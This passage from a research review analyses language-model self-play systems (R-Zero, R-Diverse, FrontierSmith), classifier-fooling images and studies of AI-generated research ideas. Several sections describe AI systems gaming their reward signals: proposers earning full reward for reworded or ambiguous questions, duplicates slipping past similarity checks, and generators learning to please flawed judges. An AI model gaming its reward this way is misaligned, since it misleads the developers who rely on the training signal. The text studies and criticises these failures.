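OMNI and its successors used a language model to judge which tasks were worth learning, but many systems that train language models on their own questions have no such check. In this form of *self-play*, a *proposer* writes questions, a *solver* learns to answer them, and the proposer's reward depends on how the solver does. The reward is often highest when about half of the solver's answers to a question are correct, or agree with each other. This discourages questions that are far too easy or far too hard, but a reworded old question can score as well as a new one, and so can a question with two defensible answers.

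### Rewarding half success

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of the same language model and no questions written by people. One copy becomes the proposer and the other the solver, and they take turns to train. During the proposer's turn, it writes mathematics questions and the solver answers each one ten times. R-Zero has no answer key, so it treats the most common answer as correct. If p̂ is the share of answers that match it, the proposer's basic reward is

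r = 1 − 2·|p̂ − ½|

R-Zero gives a question a score of 1 if five of ten answers agree, 0.6 if seven agree, and 0 if all ten agree. To penalize repetition, it then groups the questions in a batch by how many word sequences they share, and subtracts from each question's score the fraction of the batch that its group makes up. For example, if a group makes up a tenth of the batch, each question in it loses 0.1.

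When it is the solver's turn to train, the proposer writes 8,000 questions, and R-Zero keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree. The solver gets a reward of 1 for giving the majority answer and 0 otherwise. Then the cycle starts again.

Other systems have a better source of answers. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model proposes and solves coding tasks, and running the code determines the right answer. *LongZero* (2026) lists later extensions of self-play to games and agents.

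Researchers who train game-playing agents use a closely related score to choose practice levels. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) scores a level by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. This is the same learnability formula as in DiCode, and it also peaks when the agent succeeds half the time. One justification is that p measures how likely the agent is to have a success to learn from and 1 − p measures how much it could still improve, so their product roughly estimates the expected improvement.

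Rutherford and colleagues found that popular methods for choosing levels in practice tracked the agent's success rate, although they were meant to estimate how far the agent falls short of the best possible play. The agents therefore spent much of their time on levels they had already mastered. The researchers instead tested the agent on 5,000 random levels, kept the 1,000 with the highest p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level, and drew half of the training levels from those. Agents trained this way were more robust than those trained with the earlier methods in all four test settings, which included mazes and simulated robot navigation.

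They restrict the score to deterministic levels that the agent either solves or doesn't, which excludes the levels decided by chance that could mislead DiCode. A system that writes questions in ordinary language has no equivalent restriction.

### Three questions with the same score

Consider three questions, and assume that the solver's most common answer to each appears five times out of ten.

- How many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 3? The solver gets the correct answer, 333, five times and makes a different mistake in each of the other five attempts.
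- A hall has 1,000 lamps, numbered from 1, and all are lit. A caretaker switches off every even-numbered lamp, then every remaining lamp whose number is a multiple of 3. How many are still lit? The answer is again 333, and the solver again gets it five times.
- How many whole numbers are there between 10 and 20? The solver answers 9 five times, leaving out the end points, and 11 five times, counting them.

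All three questions earn the full reward of 1. The repetition penalty wouldn't treat the first two as repeats, because they share hardly any word sequences. The second is redundant variation for a solver already practising the first. The third is noise, because learning more about numbers wouldn't help the solver work out which reading the writer meant.

The outcome depends on where the solver's training labels come from. For the case where training succeeds completely, the table compares R-Zero's majority vote with a reliable teacher who accepts either answer to the ambiguous question.

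| Question | Agreement before training | Reward | After training with the teacher | After training on the majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of ability | 5 of 10 | 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Rewording | 5 of 10 | 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Ambiguous | 5 of 10 | 1 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

With the teacher, only the ambiguous question stays at 5, so it keeps earning the full reward, much as static does. In R-Zero it would probably drift away from 5, because the system has to label one of the two answers correct and then trains the solver to repeat it. Even a slight preference would tend to grow. For example, if the solver answers 9 in 60% of attempts, a majority vote over ten attempts chooses 9 about 73% of the time (with ties broken at random). The solver would acquire a habit rather than knowledge, but its rising agreement would look like learning progress. Meanwhile, the proposer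 could move on to a different ambiguity.

Researchers have observed only some of these failures. A later analysis of R-Zero provides good evidence of rewordings, and majority answers are also often wrong. The claim that ambiguous questions earn the full reward is so far only an inference from the formula. Huang and colleagues note that very low agreement often means a question is ambiguous or badly posed, and they expect the filter to remove such questions, but they don't measure how many it removes. The filter should remove a question so muddled that all ten answers differ. A question with two equally likely readings would usually get through, because the majority answer would appear five, six or seven times in 89% of cases.

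### When the majority is wrong

The majority answer gets less reliable as the questions get harder. VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling* reports that 79% of R-Zero's majority-vote labels were correct in the first round and 63% in the third, judged against a stronger language model. By the third round, the stronger model disagreed with more than a third of the labels used to train the solver. Some of those labels could still be defensible answers to ambiguous questions.

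R-Zero still helped at first, raising a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks by about 6.5 points over three rounds. After that, the score declined. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern at every model size they tried, although larger models began to decline later. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked in the first round.

They also tested removing each safeguard separately. Without the repetition penalty, the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics average fell from 49.07 to 45.76. Without the agreement filter, it fell to 47.35, and the general reasoning average fell from 31.15 to 26.69. The filter clearly matters, but it also removes questions that are too easy, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the ambiguous ones.

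Worsening labels could explain the decline on their own. But the questions were also becoming more alike.

### The diversity illusion

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tracked R-Zero's questions over several rounds. The repetition penalty kept falling, which should have meant the questions were getting more varied, but two other measures showed them becoming more similar, both to one another and to those of earlier rounds. The researchers call this the *diversity illusion* and trace it to two weaknesses in the penalty.

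The penalty compares questions only within the current batch. This leads to the *local* diversity illusion, in which a proposer can return to a type of question that earned a high reward two rounds ago. Without an archive, a population in novelty search could likewise drift back to a corner of the maze it had already explored.

The *surface* diversity illusion arises because the penalty compares wording. In Li and colleagues' bank of generated questions, three ask, in slightly different words, how many ways there are to arrange the letters of "MATHEMATICS" with no two vowels adjacent. Another three ask for the smallest n such that n, n + 1 and n + 2 are divisible by three given numbers, respectively. Only the given numbers change, so the same method solves all three questions, although the answers are 3, 20 and 54.

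### A memory of past questions

R-Diverse keeps R-Zero's basic design and adds a memory of the questions from all earlier rounds that passed the filter. It turns each question into a list of numbers and measures the similarity between two lists, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. A new question then gets the penalty

P = ½·max(0, s_max − 0.5) + ½·max(0, s_mean − 0.25)

where s_max is its similarity to the closest question in memory, and s_mean its average similarity to all of them. The first term penalises near-copies. The second penalises questions that resemble no single predecessor very closely but belong to a type that the proposer has already used heavily.

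For example, if a question has a closest similarity of 0.9 and an average of 0.35, the penalty is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. In Li and colleagues' version, the reward for half agreement is at most 0.5, so the penalty would remove half of it. An exact copy of an old question would also lose only 0.25 if its average similarity were low. The memory therefore discourages copying but doesn't prevent it, although a copy would still score lower than an equally difficult new question.

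To compare skills instead of wording, R-Diverse uses a second language model to translate each question into a short Python program that would solve it. The program must use neutral names such as x and y, which don't show whether the question was about apples or speeds, and must keep the question's numbers separate from the method. Another model turns the program into the list of numbers that the memory uses. A question about chickens and rabbits and one about cars and motorcycles should therefore get similar lists, because both programs solve the same pair of equations.

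This is a choice of behaviour space, and for mathematics it is a better one than wording. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may not work in fields where questions are hard to express as programs. It also can't detect ambiguity, because questions are compared only after they have been translated into programs, and the translating model is instructed to infer the most likely meaning of an ambiguous or flawed question instead of flagging it.

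### How much R-Diverse helped

The table gives average scores for two model sizes. The overall score averages four numbers, namely the mathematics average and the scores on three general reasoning benchmarks.

| Method | 4 billion: mathematics | 4 billion: overall | 8 billion: mathematics | 8 billion: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No self-play | 42.58 | 27.10 | 49.18 | 34.49 |
| R-Zero, three rounds | 49.07 | 34.64 | 54.69 | 38.73 |
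| R-Zero, five rounds | 42.9 | – | 53.1 | 39.2 |
| R-Diverse, three rounds | 50.68 | 36.30 | 55.40 | 40.34 |
| R-Diverse, five rounds | 52.59 | 36.68 | 56.46 | 40.75 |

After three rounds, R-Diverse leads R-Zero in mathematics by 1.6 points with the smaller model and 0.7 with the larger. These gaps could be due to chance. The smaller model's score on the 2025 AIME competition, one of the seven benchmarks averaged, rose from 2.19 after the second round to 16.04 after the fourth, which alone raises the average by two points.

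The contrast between R-Zero and R-Diverse after five rounds is much stronger for the smaller model. R-Zero had lost nearly everything it gained, while R-Diverse had improved in every round and was almost ten points ahead. R-Zero declined less with the larger model. Its mathematics score fell by 1.6 points between the third and fifth rounds, while its overall score rose slightly.

Li and colleagues then removed parts of the method from the smaller model's training. Without the memory component, the mathematics average fell from 52.59 to 49.62, and without the comparison by skill it fell to 50.50. If these figures also come from the fifth round, either part alone prevented most of R-Zero's collapse.

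The memory also supplies old questions for solver training. They make up about 30% of each round, to keep the solver from forgetting earlier skills. Leaving them out lowered performance by 1.41 points, so practising an old question again can help even though it adds nothing new to the collection.

### Did the questions become more varied?

The researchers asked GPT-4o whether each new question essentially duplicated any of the three most similar questions in memory. Over the rounds, the share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84% for R-Zero and fell from 59% to 53% for R-Diverse.

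GPT-4o therefore still counted more than half of R-Diverse's questions as duplicates, but by a standard so strict that most questions in a school textbook would count as duplicates too. Its instructions were to treat two questions as duplicates if they needed the same core method, such as the quadratic formula, and to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt.

The improvement over R-Zero is also less certain than it looks, because the three questions that GPT-4o saw were the closest by the same similarity measure that R-Diverse penalised. If the proposer had learned to write duplicates that this measure scored as dissimilar, GPT-4o would have seen three unrelated questions instead of the duplicates. Choosing the questions in some other way would have made a better test. The steady gains on the benchmarks make it unlikely that the proposer learned only to evade the measure.

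Li and colleagues also measured how much the solver learned from the questions, using 200 from each round and GPT-4o's answers as the key. The solver answered 47.5% of the first-round questions correctly before any training and 60.5% after all five rounds. This 13-point increase is modest compared with the worked example, where the solver's score on questions at the edge of its ability rises to ten out of ten. Some of the remaining questions may have been too hard, GPT-4o may have got others wrong, and some may have had no correct answer.

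The sample questions in the paper make this plausible. Li and colleagues print a series of number-theory problems to illustrate how questions get more sophisticated from round to round. The first asks for the smallest n such that n² has twice as many divisors as n. No such number exists, because a square always has an odd number of divisors. The fifth and last question, which is longer and uses more advanced ideas, defines a number n as "super-divisible" if a certain quantity leaves a prime remainder when divided by every divisor of n. No number qualifies, because 1 divides every n and always leaves a remainder of 0, which is not prime.

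One of the paper's examples of surface diversity is ambiguous. A mayor gives each of 20 houses "a unique color" from a palette of 10, so that no two neighbouring houses match, and the solver has to count the ways. Read literally, the question has an answer of 0, because 20 houses can't each have a different colour from a palette of 10. If "unique" only means that each house gets a single colour, the answer is 10 × 9¹⁹. The paper doesn't report how the solver's answers were divided. The example shows that proposers write ambiguous questions, but not how often or how well such questions are rewarded.

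### Diversity in other self-play systems

There is less evidence from other systems. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) studied the model from *Absolute Zero* and measured its entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words. Entropy fell during self-play, though it stayed higher when the model was proposing questions than when it was solving them. It fell more slowly when the researchers stopped training the model to propose questions. Low entropy makes varied questions less likely, but it doesn't directly measure their variety, because a model could put most of its probability on one next word at each step and still write about a different topic each time.

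Chae and colleagues also gave the proposer a reward that peaked at a success rate of 50%, as R-Zero's does. Final accuracy was 2% lower than with the original reward. They conclude that R-Zero's gains probably came from other parts of the system. That is a reasonable guess, but a reward may work differently in a system that checks answers by running code.

After self-play training, the model did better than the original when each had only a few attempts at a problem. With many attempts, the original did slightly better, although the difference was not statistically significant. Self-play seems to have made the model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find, and there was no sign that it could solve problems the original never would.

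*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) argues that the variety of tasks can collapse when a model keeps sampling what it already finds most probable, particularly in fields such as creative writing, where no program can check the result. The paper supports this mainly by citing other work. Its own experiment measured the variety of 1,000 queries generated in a single round, using the Vendi score, which estimates how many completely different queries would provide the same variety. Without examples to start from, DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 11.1. The best method of supplying examples raised the score to 29.1. Variety was therefore limited from the start, but the experiment didn't test whether it shrinks over successive rounds. Li and colleagues' figures for R-Zero are still the clearest measurements of that.

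### FrontierSmith and the divergence of ideas

Agreement on an answer is useless for problems that have no single answer, such as planning delivery routes, where plans can be better or worse by small amounts. *FrontierSmith* (He, Mang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses disagreement between solvers as a reason to keep a problem. The system starts with programming-contest problems that have exact solutions, and a language model changes the goal, tightens the rules for valid output or allows more general input. For example, a computer can easily find the lowest-cost way to connect all the points in a network. But if each point may have only a few connections, finding the best network becomes intractable as the number of points grows, and different shortcuts give results of different quality.

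The altered problems then go through two filters. In the first, a language model checks that each problem has a goal to optimise, no known best solution and several plausible strategies, and that a program could rank the results. When He and colleagues tested this filter, it wrongly accepted 9 of 100 contest problems and wrongly rejected 19 of 100 open-ended problems written by people.

The second filter measures *idea divergence*, which is the probability that two independent solutions use different strategies. A language model writes ten solutions, and another compares them in pairs:

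d = (pairs with different strategies) / (all pairs)

Ten solutions make 45 pairs, and d is the share of those pairs that use different strategies. If all ten solutions use the same strategy, d is 0. If eight share a strategy and the other two each have their own, 17 pairs differ and d is 0.38. An even split between two strategies gives 25/45, or 0.56. In a sample of ten problems from each source, d averaged 0.42 for FrontierSmith's problems, about 0.4 for problems written by people, and 0.14 for contest problems. An average of about 0.4 can occur when most solvers choose the same approach, so the selected problems are less varied than the phrase "idea divergence" may suggest.

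The system keeps the 100 problems with the highest divergence in each round. Two further agents build test cases and a scoring program for each, and FrontierSmith ranks the problems again by how differently the solutions score across the tests. It keeps the top 50. (He and colleagues also write that only 10% of the problems that enter the test-building stage pass it, which is hard to reconcile with keeping 50 of 100.)

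Training on 200 of these problems raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on FrontierCS, a benchmark of open-ended programming, from 1.80 to 10.62 out of 100. Training on 200 contest problems raised it only to 5.38. Training on altered problems chosen without either filter raised it to 8.57, about three-quarters of the full gain, so changing the problems mattered more than filtering them. The researchers removed both filters together, so the contribution of idea divergence alone is unknown.

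FrontierSmith doesn't compare problems with one another, so idea divergence can't screen out rewordings. If solvers take different approaches to a delivery problem, their approaches should differ just as much when the same problem is reworded to be about ambulances.

### Could vagueness cause the divergence?

A vague problem could also make solvers' ideas diverge. Suppose a problem asks for a "good" delivery plan without saying whether that means fast or cheap. If half the solvers minimise time and half minimise cost, and each group uses its own standard method, the divergence is 0.56. This is well above the average for FrontierSmith's problems, although neither version takes any inventiveness to solve. The ambiguous question that splits ten answers five to five has the same problem.

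The second ranking wouldn't necessarily expose the vagueness. The scoring program has to use one meaning, say speed. If the five fast plans score 0.8 on every test and the five cheap ones score 0, the average difference between two solutions is 0.8 × 25/45, or 0.44. The average for FrontierSmith's problems is 0.14, so the vague problem would rank very high again.

Other parts of the system offer some protection against vague problems. The first filter requires a goal that a program can score, and the agent that writes the scoring program should revise it if the scores do not match the quality of the solutions. The two problems that He and colleagues print in full also state exact formulas for the cost and the score, which leaves little room for different readings of the goal. These checks probably keep vague problems rare in the final set, even though the measure of divergence favours them.

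He and colleagues call divergence a necessary but not sufficient sign that a problem is open-ended, but they don't test whether vagueness increases it. They could delete the scoring formula from problems that passed the filter and measure divergence again. If it rose, they would know that the filter can pass a problem because its goal is unclear, not because it allows a variety of ideas.

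## Human and model judges of images and research ideas

Many of the systems in the last two sections let a language model decide what counted as interesting or new, and their designers rarely compared its decisions with anyone else's. Experiments with evolved pictures and machine-written research ideas allowed that comparison, because people could look at the pictures a classifier had approved, and researchers could carry out the ideas or search for earlier papers that contained them.

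### Static labelled as a lion

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and assigns a probability, also called its confidence, to each category on a fixed list. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used this confidence as the fitness function of an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm kept one champion picture per category. At each step it mutated a randomly chosen picture and scored the result with the classifier. The new picture replaced the champion of every category in which it scored higher.

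Nguyen and colleagues tried two ways of encoding a picture. In the first, every pixel was a separate number that started at random and mutated independently. In the second, a small network called a CPPN (compositional pattern-producing network) took a pixel's position as input and gave its colour as output. One change to a CPPN affects the whole picture, so the results tend to have symmetry and repetition. People had already used CPPNs to breed recognisable objects on the website Picbreeder by choosing which pictures would be the parents of the next generation. The researchers therefore knew that the encoding could produce such pictures, and they hoped that selection by a classifier would produce them too.

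| Classifier | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 10 categories | Separate pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| Handwritten digits, 10 categories | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
| Photographs, 1,000 categories | Separate pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| Photographs, 1,000 categories | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Most of the pictures were unrecognisable to people. Evolving each pixel separately worked less well against the photograph classifier, but it still reached at least 99% confidence in 45 categories, and the classifier labelled one picture of static a lion. The classifier's median confidence for CPPN pictures was 88.11%, about the same as for real photographs, so a filter requiring the confidence of a typical photograph would have accepted about half of the CPPN pictures.

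The way a classifier calculates its confidence helps to explain this. It gives every category k a score sₖ and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(k | x) = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Confidence depends only on the differences between scores. With 1,000 categories, a score 16.1 higher than all the others produces a confidence of 99.99%, whether or not the picture resembles anything in the training data. The categories do not include "none of these". The evolved pictures therefore needed only features that set one category apart from the other 999. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many pictures repeated one such feature, and removing some copies often lowered the confidence slightly.

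Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a model that also estimated p(x), the probability of the picture, might be harder to fool, because it could lower its confidence in improbable pictures. But a picture of a truly new kind is also improbable, so such a model might also reject the pictures the search was meant to find.

### Teaching the classifier to say no

The researchers then added a category for fooling images, filled it with evolved pictures and retrained the classifiers. This didn't help with digits, even after 15 rounds, but with photographs it cut the median confidence that evolution could reach from 88.1% to 11.7%.

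Nguyen and colleagues also showed the retrained photograph classifier 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder, and it put 45 of them in the new category. They count these answers as correct, since the pictures did come from CPPNs, and conclude that the classifier had learned the general look of CPPN pictures. The same answers would be a serious fault in a judge of novelty. People had bred those pictures because they liked them, but the classifier grouped them with junk based on their shared style.

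Adding more judges helped only partly. When a picture's score was the average from three different networks, evolution still reached at least 90% confidence in 231 of the 1,000 categories, and the median confidence was 65.2%. The networks had all been trained on the same photographs, so their mistakes overlapped. A second network gave a picture the same label as the network that had guided its evolution about 64% of the time when the two had the same design, and about a fifth of the time when their designs differed.

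### Innovation Engines

Some of the evolved pictures, including a bagel, a strawberry and a monarch butterfly, resembled their category once a viewer knew the label. Nguyen and colleagues entered such pictures in a selective competition at the University of Wyoming Art Museum, which accepted and displayed them. In a companion paper, they proposed using the same combination of classifier and evolution as a creative method, called an Innovation Engine.

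*Hierarchical Behavioral Repertoires with Unsupervised Descriptors* (2018) explains how the method works. The classifier's label serves as the behaviour space, so two pictures count as different if they appear to show different things. Its confidence serves as the fitness, so the search favours pictures with an unambiguous label. This is an attractive solution to the problem of the random screen, where any two frames are far apart in pixels. No simple formula for distance between pixels separates a strawberry from a doughnut, but a classifier has learned to do so from examples. The method produced some pictures that looked like strawberries and others that looked like doughnuts.

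Innovation Engines and the fooling experiments used the same kind of judge, so high confidence from that judge doesn't distinguish good pictures from bad ones. The museum's decision also doesn't show how often the method works, because the researchers had already selected pictures that resembled something.

A fixed list of labels also limits the search. Once every category has a champion, the search can only replace champions with images that the network labels more confidently, which can lead to fooling images. Jeff Clune, one of the three researchers, told Vice in *How Automating Evolution Could Give Machines Imaginations* that a real breakthrough would need unsupervised learning, in which a network learns from data without labels. At the time, such methods mostly worked much worse than training on labelled examples.

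### Gemini and the can lids

These classifiers are more than a decade old, and newer models can describe a picture in words instead of choosing from a list. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, replaced the people on Picbreeder with Gemini 2.5, a vision-language model. In each session, the model spent 20 generations choosing which pictures in a grid to breed, then published a result that later sessions could build on.

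They measured how widely each archive spread, using image features for visual coverage and model-written captions for semantic coverage. The model's figures are averages over six runs of 2,000 sessions each.

| Who chose | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Gemini 2.5, default | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Gemini 2.5, longer memory | 0.512 | 0.661 |
| Gemini 2.5, 1,000 agents | 0.665 | 0.734 |
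| People | 0.681 | 0.730 |

By default, the model's choices produced hardly more variety than random ones, and one setting with a longer memory did clearly worse. With 1,000 agents, the model came close to people. But that archive also contained regions of dense, hard-to-interpret patterns, which Earle and colleagues compare to the old fooling images. These patterns may have raised the coverage, which measures spread, not whether a picture is worth looking at.

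In the run with the longer memory, a fresh copy of the model rated published pictures from 1 to 5. Every picture on the leaderboard was a soda-can lid seen from above, with a rating of 5 and a title such as "Pop Top" or "Photorealistic Can Top". Any one of these lids may deserve its rating, because it is hard to breed a convincing can lid from abstract patterns. The tenth lid is a redundant variation, but rating each picture on its own quality does not penalize redundancy.

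Earle and colleagues also compared three networks that each produce a picture of a skull. In the network bred by people, changing a single weight could open the mouth or make an eye wink. In the one trained directly by gradient descent, such changes ruined the picture. In the one bred by Gemini, the picture remained a skull, but the weights had no clear meaning. This comparison is only an illustration, but it suggests that judging only finished pictures can miss what makes one a good starting point for the next.

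### The best of 4,000 ideas

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, collected three sets of 49 ideas for new ways of prompting language models, on topics such as bias or factual errors. For the first set, 49 researchers in natural language processing wrote one idea each. For the second, an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated an idea on the same topic as each human idea. The third set also came from the agent, but Si chose the ideas instead of using the agent's own ranking.

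A language model rewrote all the ideas in the same style, and in a small test experts could only guess which ones came from people. Then 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews without knowing who or what had produced each idea. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average novelty rating was 4.84 for people's ideas, 5.64 for the agent's top-ranked ideas and 5.81 for the agent's ideas that the researcher had chosen. The agent's advantage in novelty was statistically significant whether Si and colleagues treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. Its ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference could be due to chance.

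The people had not offered their best work. Of the 49, 37 had thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on. The agent had chosen from 4,000 short ideas it wrote on each topic, using a prompt that listed the titles of earlier ideas and asked for no repeats. Si and colleagues counted an idea as a duplicate if its text had a similarity above 0.8 to any earlier idea. Only about 200 of the 4,000, or 5%, were not duplicates, and each new batch contained fewer non-duplicates than the last.

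The exact share depends on the threshold, which the researchers set by looking at examples. But the agent was evidently running out of new ideas, so generating more would mostly have produced redundant variations. The reviewers did not see this because each read only a handful of ideas that had already passed the filter.

### Carrying the ideas out

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then recruited 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the agent's. Each researcher received a randomly chosen idea from their preferred topics, spent about 100 hours on it and wrote a four-page paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. A new group of 58 reviewers judged the papers and code blind.

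| Ideas | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's, before | 4.91 | 4.40 | 4.83 | 4.60 |
| People's, after | 4.90 | 4.48 | 4.78 | 3.97 |
| Agent's, before | 5.78 | 5.65 | 6.00 | 5.38 |
| Agent's, after | 4.73 | 3.90 | 4.13 | 3.41 |

The scores of the agent's ideas fell significantly more than those of people's ideas on all four measures. The agent's ideas also finished below people's on all four, but with 43 projects that reversal could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude only that the agent's early lead disappeared.

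Si and colleagues read the reviewers' comments to find out why. Before the work was done, reviewers often assumed that a method would succeed, and some wrote that their rating depended on it. Afterwards, nearly all of them considered the actual results, and they also noticed weak comparisons and heavy computing requirements. Six of the agent's ideas had originally included evaluations by people, such as native speakers, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring. This change could also have contributed, but leaving out the six ideas did not change the conclusions.

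The full-point fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because carrying out an idea doesn't change whether somebody had it before. Reviewers may give less credit for novelty when a method fails. They may also have recognised earlier work more easily when they had a full paper to read, and they spent an average of 52 minutes on each review, compared with 32 in the first study.

### Old papers in new words

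Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that 50 machine-written research documents were plagiarised and to look for the sources. Thirty-six were new proposals made with Si and colleagues' agent, four were examples that Si and colleagues had published, and ten were papers by The AI Scientist, an automated research system.

A score of 5 meant that the method matched one or two earlier papers point by point, and a 4 meant that a significant part of it came from two or three papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the earlier papers' authors to check these claims. Seven documents kept a score of 5 and five kept a 4, together 24% of the documents. The figure was 36% when it included claims that couldn't be checked because the earlier papers' authors couldn't be reached. The confirmed cases include five of the 14 examples that the two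 earlier projects had chosen to show publicly.

One of those five proposes measuring a language model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". The same method appears in a 2023 paper, which calls the graph a "weighted adjacency matrix". The reviewers in Si and colleagues' study missed the match. They knew to look for earlier work, since 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers as evidence that an idea wasn't new. But they had about half an hour per idea and no particular reason to be suspicious.

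Experts who expect plagiarism may also see too much of it. In four cases, the researchers who wrote the supposed source lowered the score by at least two points. More importantly, nobody in the study searched human-written proposals in the same way. Researchers reinvent things too, so the 24% isn't evidence that models do it more often than people.

The agent's own check for copies had removed only about 1% of its proposals. To test such checks, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals and counted how often each method detected the copy.

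| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Model receives the proposal and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| Model searches a database of papers, then compares | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| Model relies on memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |

Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, an academic search system, caught none of the 36 copies that Gupta and Pruthi tested them on. GPT-4o scored higher working from memory, but perhaps only because it had written the copies.

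Finding the source is evidently the main difficulty. If the models compared texts equally well once they had found the source, Claude's searches must have found it about 58% of the time and GPT-4o's about 77%. Real cases should be harder, because an idea may combine several papers. Every proposal in the test was a copy, so a method that called everything plagiarism would have scored 100%. The figures therefore don't measure how many original ideas these checks would reject.

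Still, the top row is some of the best evidence for model judges. Rewording defeats a program that matches text, as it defeated R-Zero's repetition penalty, but a model given both documents can usually tell that they describe the same method.

### Agreement with reviewers

Judging an idea without a source to compare it with is much harder. Si and colleagues took the ideas with review scores in the top and bottom quarters of the first study and tested whether various judges could tell which group an idea belonged to. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

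| Judge | Agreement with reviewers |
|---|---|
| Other expert reviewers | 56.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, comparing pairs | 53.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, giving scores | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o, giving scores | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o, comparing pairs | 45.0% |
| The AI Scientist's reviewer | 43.3% |

The models' figures are all consistent with a test of 60 ideas (53.3% is 32 out of 60). With so few ideas, guessing could easily score anywhere from about 37% to 63%, so the ranking of the models means little, and none clearly did better than chance. The experts hardly agreed with one another either. On the same measure, reviewers of finished papers agreed 66.0% of the time at one large conference and 71.9% at another.

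Claude did better on ideas taken from finished papers. When Si and colleagues turned conference submissions into proposals and paired accepted with rejected ones, Claude picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time, so they used it to rank the agent's ideas. That accuracy didn't carry over to untried ideas, perhaps because authors describe a method differently once they know it works. Some of the accepted papers may also have been in Claude's training data.

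These are models from 2024, and stronger ones may do better. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), citing work from 2025, reports that model judges vary greatly in reliability from task to task and that researchers need to check them against people. It adds that language models focus too much on technical validity in their reviews and less on novelty than expert reviewers do. A judge with that bias would be poor at filtering out trivial variations, since a reworded old idea can be technically sound.

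Closer agreement with reviewers would not be enough. In the execution study, ratings from before and after the ideas were carried out were mostly only weakly correlated, and for the agent's ideas the correlation in excitement was moderately negative. A model that perfectly matched the reviewers who rated the ideas beforehand would also have rated the agent's ideas higher.

### What a ranking throws away

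People can't replace the models for most of this work. The agent wrote 28,000 ideas across the seven topics. Reviewing each idea once, at the pace and pay of the first study, would take nearly 15,000 hours and cost $700,000. A filter has to shrink the pool before experts see it, and nobody notices when it wrongly rejects an idea.

In the third set of ideas in the first study, only 17 of the 49 ideas that the researcher chose were also among those the model had ranked highest. The researcher's choices got higher average ratings than the model's on every measure, with 5.34 overall compared with 4.85. The choices reflect one person's taste, but the ratings suggest that the model was passing over ideas at least as good as those it kept.

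Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrote, ranked and checked the ideas. If it didn't know an earlier paper, it could reinvent that paper's method and then judge it to be new. A database search should reduce this problem, but the model also wrote the search queries. Using a separate model as the judge would help only where it knew papers that the first model didn't. Similarly, three image classifiers were harder to fool than one but still shared many mistakes.

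### Choosing by a score and training on it

Choosing the highest-rated idea from a pool is a mild way of optimising against a judge. Suppose a judge scores 200 ideas, and each score is the idea's true quality plus an unrelated error, both varying around zero with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best idea will have a quality of about 2.7, and the top score will be about 3.9, half of it quality and half error. If the errors are three times as large, the top score averages 8.7, but only 0.9 of that is quality.

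Selection by a poor judge therefore still helps a little in this example, although the winner's score greatly overstates its quality. A search that can keep altering its candidates is more dangerous, because it isn't limited to the errors already in the pool. Evolution kept changing pictures until the classifier labeled them with almost complete confidence, but people still couldn't recognize anything in most of them. Training a generator on a judge's score is closer to this kind of search, because each round makes the generator produce more of whatever scored well in the last.

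Si and colleagues suggest training a model on the results of past research to predict how well an idea will work, then using its predictions to reward an idea generator. These predictions would be a better basis for the reward than first impressions, which the execution study found unreliable. But the generator could still learn to produce ideas that the model overrates. To detect this, researchers would have to keep carrying out a sample of the ideas, each of which takes about a hundred hours.
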